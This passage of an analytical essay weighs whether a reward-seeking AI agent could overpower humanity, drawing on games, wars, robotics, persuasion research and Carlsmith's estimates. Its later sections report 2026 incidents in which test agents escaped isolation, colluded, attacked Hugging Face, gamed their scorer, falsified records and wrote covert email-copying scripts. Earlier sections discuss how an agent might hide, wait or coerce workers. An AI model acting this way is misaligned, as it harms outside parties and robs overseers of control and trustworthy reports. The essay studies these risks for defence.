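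The Go results also suggest that an agent that can query an AI guardian as often as the attackers queried KataGo may find something harmful that the guardian approves, even if the guardian is more capable overall. Keeping the guardian's responses secret, or limiting how many attempts the agent gets, would make this harder.

### Games with hidden information

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but an agent and its opponents would hide things from each other. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's 40 pieces, and each tries to capture the other's hidden flag. A good player has to bluff, gather information and guess which pieces are worth attacking.

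In 2022, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind described DeepNash, a Stratego program that won 84% of its 50 ranked games against expert players on an online platform. That put it among the platform's top three, although it did not clearly surpass the best people. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that they had trained a program to play far better than the best people for only a few thousand dollars.

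The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 games in an online league, where it exchanged written messages with human players. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero succeeded by getting people to cooperate with it, which an agent short of resources would also have to do.

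We can therefore no longer assume that people are better at secrecy and negotiation. But these programs started with roughly the same resources as their opponents, so we can't infer from their results how large a disadvantage they could have overcome. Stratego players also know which pieces their opponent started with, just not how they are arranged. In a contest between people and an agent, each side might have capabilities the other had not imagined.

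### Wars between unequal sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had roughly ten times the material power of the other, judged by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 70% of them. But the weaker sides did better over time, and after 1950 they won slightly more than half.

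With an exponent of 1, Tullock's function gives a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources a 9% chance of winning. To win 30% of the time, that side would have to be about four times as effective per unit of resources as its opponent. Writers such as Bostrom expect a superintelligence to have a much larger advantage than that, so one might infer from the wars that an agent could overcome a very large gap.

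Arreguín-Toft's explanation makes this less clear. He distinguishes direct strategies, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones such as guerrilla warfare, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won about three-quarters of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won a little over 60% of the time when they used different kinds.

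In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's weaker army fought an American-led coalition conventionally, with tanks and fixed defences, and lost within about six weeks. In Vietnam, the communist forces often avoided the large battles that American commanders wanted. They suffered far heavier losses but kept fighting until the United States withdrew. They did not defeat the American army or threaten the American mainland.

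In 1975 another political scientist, Andrew Mack, had pointed out that the weaker side in such wars is fighting for survival, while the stronger side can withdraw. People could not withdraw from a contest with an agent that threatened their food and electricity, so they would have much more reason to continue than the United States had in Vietnam. An agent might therefore do better to settle for the kind of guarded headquarters Karnofsky describes, which governments might decide to leave alone.

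Guerrillas also benefit from needing very little. They can hide among sympathetic villagers and fight for years with only rifles and basic food. An agent that needs many chips and steady electricity cannot operate that way, although a smaller copy running on scattered computers might come closer.

The record of weaker sides winning wars could also favour people if the agent had already seized control of most infrastructure, because people would then be the weaker side. They could sabotage power lines and refuse to work instead of attacking the agent's defences directly. However, guerrillas have often won because voters or politicians on the other side grew tired of the fighting. Cohen's agent has no voters, and its objective includes no penalty for continuing to fight.

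The weaker sides won these wars through their choice of strategy, determination and often help from another country, and not usually because their leaders were more intelligent. Like the Spanish conquests, the wars are good evidence that the side with more resources can lose, but poor evidence of how much superior intelligence adds. The sample also leaves out groups so weak that they surrendered without a war, so 30% is probably too high an estimate of how often a much weaker side wins.

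### What games leave out

Games are better evidence about skill because their rules are fixed and everyone knows what counts as winning, so we can measure the players' abilities and repeat the contest. These features also let Leela practise, but an agent fighting humanity might not know whether its position was safe until people attacked it.

In a real contest, unlike in chess, both sides can also change the rules. A government could forbid anonymous rental of computing power, or order hospitals and power companies to disconnect from the internet. An agent could persuade another government to protect it, and a general can change sides.

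The agent could also acquire resources, whereas a chess player such as Leela can gain material only by promoting a pawn. An agent that started with 1% of its opponents' resources and doubled them every month would catch up in less than seven months if theirs stayed the same. titotal accepts that the real world favours the more intelligent side more than chess does, because it allows for secret information, new technology and betrayal.

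But titotal also points out that an agent caught early could face the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for electricity and servers. One reader replied, much as Bostrom would, that an agent would not reveal itself when it was weakest, whereas a chess player who gives up a queen before the game has to start from a weak position. The same reader noted that people regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games even when the computer gets many extra resources. Those opponents usually follow routines that experienced players learn to predict. As in odds chess and the attacks on KataGo, the side that has studied its opponent can win from a position that looks hopeless.

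## Whether the agent could manage without people

An agent that set out to defeat humanity would depend on people, much as the computers that run Leela depend on electricity from a grid that people maintain. To secure its reward for a million years, it would need power, repairs and replacement chips for that long, so it would have to replace human workers or keep them working.

*Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to maintain and extend their hardware, power and supplies without human labour. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This requires robots, mines and factories as well as capable software, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would fail the test if it needed people to do the repairs.

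### From the power station to the chip factory

A data centre stops working soon after it loses electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Gas-fired power stations mostly burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, coal-fired ones usually store weeks of fuel, and nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels need no fuel, but somebody still has to repair the power lines.

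Few of the people involved work at the data centre. BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center* reports that the developer of a 60-megawatt site expects it to create about 300 construction jobs but only 24 permanent ones. At the same number of permanent jobs per megawatt, New Carlisle would need about 400 permanent staff. An agent could conceivably recruit or replace 400 people, but those workers rely on many more people who supply fuel, spare parts and chips.

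AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, at about five to seven years. To replace one, people mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips also need. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire memory output for 2026.

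Much of the knowledge behind this work exists only in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost thousands of workers who know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be good enough at experimenting to rediscover it. The second reply is weaker for an agent that has already defeated people, since it would have to experiment while its existing chips wore out.

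The industry is also growing very fast, and for now its growth depends on human permission. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, August 2026) reports a planned site with nearly ten times New Carlisle's power. SpaceX has proposed a 6-gigawatt campus in Arizona and cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, but the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center*, 2026). In a Gallup poll, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*, 2026).

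### Why an early victory could be a defeat

An agent that killed everyone today would lose its power supply and then its hardware, which AI Impacts calls suicide for the AI. Any victory that wrecked industry would have the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of defeating people, but only a 50% chance of keeping its machines running afterwards. Its chance of lasting reward is then 45%, so it should wait if it could get an average reward of 0.6 by behaving well.

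The agent might have decades to solve the problem, however, because it would inherit everything people had already made. On the cheapest assumption about running costs, a million copies would need only about 18,000 of the leading developers' 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If chips last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, a stock of *N*₀ chips shrinks to *N* after

$$t = 6\,\ln\frac{N_0}{N}\ \text{years}$$

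which gives about 35 years for the stock to fall from 6.1 million to 18,000. Chips that all wore out at about the same age would give the agent much less time, though it could keep some unplugged as spares. It could also collect chips and solar panels from ordinary buildings.

It would still need hands to do the collecting. Suppose that each working robot, with all the other machines behind it, adds *b* new robots a year, and that a robot lasts *L* years on average. The number of robots *R* then changes at the rate

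$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \left(b - \frac{1}{L}\right)R$$

so the population grows only if *b* times *L* is greater than 1. If robots last five years, each has to add one replacement in that time. If they last a week, each has to add more than 52 a year. A large stock of inherited chips is useful only if the agent's robots pass this threshold before the stock runs out, and the robots of 2026 depend on human factories and repairers.

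### Robots in 2026

General-purpose robots are already fairly cheap. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the price of the Chinese company Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and says that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

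The calculation assumes that the robot keeps working for six weeks. Lee worries about robots that have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn down. Such a robot would do about $5,000 worth of work before it broke. He is also sceptical about robot hands, which have far fewer touch sensors than human ones and can crush what they pick up.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and Binder gives good evidence for this. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a cable-operated prosthesis that has only two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a lot of skilled work under competent control. But a surgeon's remote manipulator has a maintenance crew,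 so these examples do not address Lee's point about durability.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and could exist within five. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree surprisingly little about manufacturing. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, and Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13, ignoring breakages. Needing ten times as many robots therefore adds only about three years. The two forecasts differ by decades mostly because Lee doubts that robots good enough to begin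 this production exist yet. He cites the delivery company Starship, whose simple sidewalk robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but have not.

### How fast a machine economy could grow

Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, the agent's industrial capacity could grow very quickly. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then take over the work and reproduce themselves about once a year. Eventually, extremely small machines might reproduce themselves in days or weeks.

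For the later stages, Davidson and Hadshar rely on experience curves, which show how production gets cheaper as total output grows, and on comparisons with fast-breeding organisms. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every *k* doublings, we calculate that it falls below a week after about 2*k* years, which is about two years if *k* is 1 and ten if *k* is 5.

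The number of robots grows 64-fold along the way in the fast case and about a billionfold in the slow case. Anything like today's robots would run into physical limits long before multiplying a billionfold. Doubling the world's present energy use about 13 times would bring it level with all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resources as a limit alongside the case for weekly doubling. Weekly doubling therefore depends on improving the technology quickly or making the machines much smaller. Nobody has tested an experience curve over a billionfold expansion.

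Binder avoids these uncertainties by assuming no new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He combines these with tables of each industry's equipment and buildings to calculate how fast an economy could expand if robots did all the work and its products went back into building more capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method for finding this maximum rate.

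With only one industry, the growth rate would be

$$g = s\,q - \delta$$

where *q* is the value that a dollar's worth of machines and buildings produces in a year after paying for materials, *s* is the share of this that goes into new machines and buildings, and δ is the share of existing ones that wears out. Take 0.75 for *q* and 0.12 for δ, as an illustration. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as they roughly do now, the economy doubles in about 23 years. If they consume none of it, it doubles in 1.1 years. People have little reason to reinvest so much today, because there would be no workers for the new factories. Robots remove that limit.

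Binder's results from the full tables are:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation with 2017 methods | About a year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under two years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Electricity, starting from today's economy | About four years, then two for the next doubling |

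He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate, because they make up a small share of the economy. In an interview with Forethought, he also discusses the thermodynamic limits on physical growth.

The tables measure real industries, so Binder's estimate is better grounded than the case for weekly doubling. But it assumes an AI that can already do people's cognitive work and operate machinery at a competitive cost. Cotra and Lee disagree about when that will be possible, and the tables can't resolve their disagreement. The tables do suggest that people would lose their leverage quickly afterwards, since in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

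Binder considers the possibility that people will still have to do one task in 20. He argues that workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is right about growth but misleading about a contest, because if the remaining task is essential, the people who do it could stop the other 19 by refusing to work. An economy could therefore become very large and almost entirely automated while still depending on people's willingness to work.

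### Keeping people at work

An agent could win before it was self-sufficient if enough people kept working for it. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world and hold it robustly while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, gives a popular version of this argument, saying that people already build power stations, chip factories and data centres for AI, so a patient AI could let them carry on for a century. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025. But people are spending this money on machines they expect to control, so it is poor evidence that they would keep building for an agent that had seized those machines.

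Many workers might still do their jobs if the agent paid them. An engineer at a power station already works for owners she has never met, and her family needs the electricity as much as the agent does. A strike that shut down the whole grid would hurt people first. Workers could instead cut off particular data centres, as long as they controlled the switches and knew which sites to disconnect. Data centres used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and are projected to use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to the Department of Energy report that AIAIAI.FYI cites.

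Cotra and Lee discuss a cruder arrangement, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Threats might force some people to comply. Under the lower assumptions about how much compute each copy of the AI needs, the leading developers' chips could run enough copies to watch ten million workers individually. However, a copy that relies on a technician's unwritten knowledge may not be able to tell sabotage from an accidental fault.

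Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She expects that number to shrink, and worries that once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or coerced people would be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the small jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile.

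#### What the persuasion experiments can show

Persuading people would take less effort than threatening them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

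The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Loyal AI assistants like those Buterin imagines could presumably produce counterarguments just as fast, so an agent might lose this advantage against people who had them.

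Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Both effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. After about four and a half months, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

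The study is strong evidence that AI could recruit some helpers through text, particularly for small favours. An agent that needs people to maintain a power grid has to influence them for years and ask them to give up much more than a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because an agent could talk to its workers every day. Their participants had also agreed to take part, and nobody warned them that the persuader was an enemy.

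#### What the laboratory trial can show

People willing to help the agent may still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting practical tasks. Half could use only the ordinary internet, while the other half could also use the best language models of mid-2025. On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

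By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Novices seem to benefit much more from AI when they only have to answer questions or write code. In the trial, both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

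So few people succeeded in the trial that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

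The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that good written advice can quickly turn anyone into a skilled worker, at least with models from mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about an agent that chose and supervised its own workers. The novices had to decide for themselves what to ask, whereas an agent could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened. It could also hire or threaten people who already had the skills, but it would then depend on a smaller group who are harder to replace.

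### How long the leverage lasts

An agent's dependence on people protects them best when the agent is in a hurry. A reward-seeking agent that expects its developer to replace it within two years cannot wait for self-sufficiency on either Cotra's forecast or Lee's, so if it acts at all, it has to act while people still run its power stations. An agent that expects to keep running for a million years can wait for capable robots even if they take Lee's 50 years, just as it could wait for people to trust it.

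Companies are also working to end AI's dependence on people. Cotra expects AI developers and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper. A government could insist on keeping people in essential jobs, but Binder thinks a country that refused full automation would fall far behind one that allowed it. For people to keep their leverage, the countries able to build automated industries would probably have to agree not to.

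Such an agreement would also need to identify the jobs that matter. Cotra guesses that the chain from mines to data centres still needs tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain, count the people, and track how the number changes.

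## Whether people would notice and stop it in time

People's control over an agent's electricity and machines helps only if they notice what the agent is doing and act in time. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers how likely this is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power and preventing it from getting or keeping any. Correction might be easy if a laboratory saw a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

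### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith sets out six steps that lead to catastrophe by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to estimate the same probabilities. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares their answers from May 2023 with his own.

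| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
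| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's numbers multiply to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%.

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step assumes that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By then people have failed to stop them at least once, so the fourth step also depends partly on whether people can correct the problem. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps puts the chance of going from attractive but unsafe systems to the loss of human power at 26% on Carlsmith's numbers and 1.25% on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, so the two sides disagree mainly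 about how well people would cope.

Neither figure is the chance that one agent would win a contest. Carlsmith counts the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, including ones much weaker than the agents Cohen has in mind. A patient agent might also do very little damage until it was ready, in which case people would not have a trillion dollars of damage to warn them.

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that weaker systems will probably seek power first, and do it clumsily. He calls these early failures warning shots. A serious one could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even a ban on some kinds of system. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power than they might have, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He also points out that an agent's success depends on its opposition, which will have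 better defences by then than when he was writing.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody catches. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would notice, so the number of incidents may fall while the underlying problem remains. Some developers will carry on regardless, because they want profit or fear a rival. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments took up the issue at a high level in the late 1960s.

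If AI improves very quickly, people will have little time between the first warnings and the arrival of systems they can't stop. Carlsmith also describes agents that behave well for a long time after deployment, then join another system's attack once it has weakened civilisation enough to make joining worth the risk.

The superforecasters' written arguments did not move Carlsmith much, and he is unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, though he says the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Both sets of numbers are judgements made before anyone had watched a large group of AI agents get loose, as happened in 2026.

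### An attack test with nobody defending

In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well AI could attack computer networks. One test simulates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

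With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish the institute's other simulation, where the April version stalled partway, so the improvement is probably real. The institute expects both results would have been better with a larger computing budget, because performance was still rising when the model reached the limit.

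The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute plans tests with active monitoring and people responding in real time, The Decoder reports.

Defenders could make a large difference to an attack with so many steps. If each step independently has a probability *q* of alerting someone who then stops the attack, the chance of getting through all 32 is

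$$(1-q)^{32}$$

which is 72% if *q* is 1%, 19% if it is 5%, and 3% if it is 10%. A skilled attacker would choose quieter steps, and the chances would not really be independent. The formula also assumes that whoever receives the alert acts on it, and at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that did not always happen.

### How people noticed the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran each agent in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days.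 About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, The Record reports.

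OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains most of the dates below. The date when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of an internal service | Responders traced an alert to the test, and advised that it did not have to stop |
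| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline and cancelled the agents' access |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
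| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, realised that the attackers were its own agents, and stopped the tests |
| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved, then stopped all training and use of the main one |

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The people who investigated it worked out that the agents were using an internal service to pass messages, but nobody stopped the test. A second alert on 5 July led to a much stronger response, but OpenAI still restarted its cyber tests two days later. The company acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages, and that some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

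OpenAI took 23 days after the first alert to discover that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face, which was dealing with an obvious intruder, cut the agents off two days after they entered its main systems. This suggests that people respond much faster to an attack on themselves than to odd behaviour by a system they are testing. That is worrying because a reward-seeking agent in a contest with humanity would probably start inside its developer's own systems.

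Even after Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's passwords and similar credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

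Hugging Face's defenders also tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters hindered them. Buterin's argument for defence relies on people having AI that helps them. Such AI existed here, but its developers had not arranged for a company under attack to use it. According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, which Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* summarises, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

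### What ended the attack

Hugging Face cut off the agents within days, OpenAI identified and stopped them, and the damage was limited. These events could be read as a success for human control, but the attack was already fading before Hugging Face acted. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many agents had reached the end of their runs, including every central coordinator the investigators could identify. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for.

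OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. To pass their test, the agents decided to fool the program that would score their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated. Like Cohen's agent with its sheet of paper, they tried to get the score without doing the work it was supposed to measure. But Wijk and colleagues describe no plan by the agents to keep running after the test or to disable the people who could shut them down. An agent that counted rewards over a million years would first have tried to keep its run from ending.

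The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program. The agents wrote out their reasoning where people could later read it, and OpenAI found that they were "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception. An agent preparing for a contest with people would have good reason to keep such plans out of the record.

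The comparison also favours people in one respect, because responders who know that hundreds of agents can attack an outside company should be quicker to stop the next attack. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had never seen this happen, and thought they were watching agents misbehave in a test.

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents. The company uses an automatic reviewer to check what agents do in its commercial products, but did not apply it to these tests. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. In a new test based on the same exercises, OpenAI also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. These results are encouraging, but the agents were not trying to avoid the reviewer.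 The attacks on the Go program KataGo showed that an opponent that can study a defence may find a way past it.

#### Cooperation and clean-up

The agents cooperated better than we might expect of separate reward seekers. Each had its own task and score, but some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail so that the others could learn from the result. Other agents recruited them, looking for ones that had little computing budget left or had already spoiled their chance of passing. Such an agent loses little by helping, although a pure reward seeker would still gain nothing from it. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to cooperate in training. If so, a developer could create this danger by teaching agents to work together, even without giving them a shared reward.

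Stopping one group of agents did not entirely remove the threat. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same service. OpenAI shut down another version from the original model family on 29 July, nine days after it understood what was happening. In a contest, people would have to find all such material while the agent tried to hide it.

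#### How far we can trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all the material themselves, so they relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that their own agents made errors and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that these agents had lied to them. This is a small real example of Karnofsky's worry that the AI people turn to for help might be on the other side.

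OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7–13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It did not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the most important question for judging how close the incident came to a real contest.

### Incidents that took months to come out

People noticed the Hugging Face attack quickly, partly because its victim fought back and then announced it. Some of OpenAI's other incidents took longer to become public. In September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents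 of agents going rogue*). It also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 16 October 2026) reports cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Such a delay would be very dangerous if the agent were using the time to prepare for something.

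California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and that agents reached government databases containing sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says that it has investigated thoroughly, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

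People sometimes caught an agent before it did any harm. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email.

The known delays probably understate how long people take to notice incidents. An incident is recorded only after somebody finds it, so the slowest discoveries are still missing. As far as anyone knows, most of these agents also made no sustained effort to hide from people.

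#### The response so far

Carlsmith expected serious failures to change how people behave, and the response in 2026 partly supports this. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause on its most capable models in September after further incidents. According to Inc. Russia, it also introduced a round-the-clock response system and agreed to let researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its internal systems. But Apollo Research can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

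Pauses show that a developer can slow down when it is worried enough. They are weaker evidence that all developers would stop for as long as necessary, since a developer gives up far less by pausing temporarily than by abandoning a product while rivals continue. OpenAI could also switch off the models it was pausing whenever it liked, which would no longer be possible with an agent that had won.

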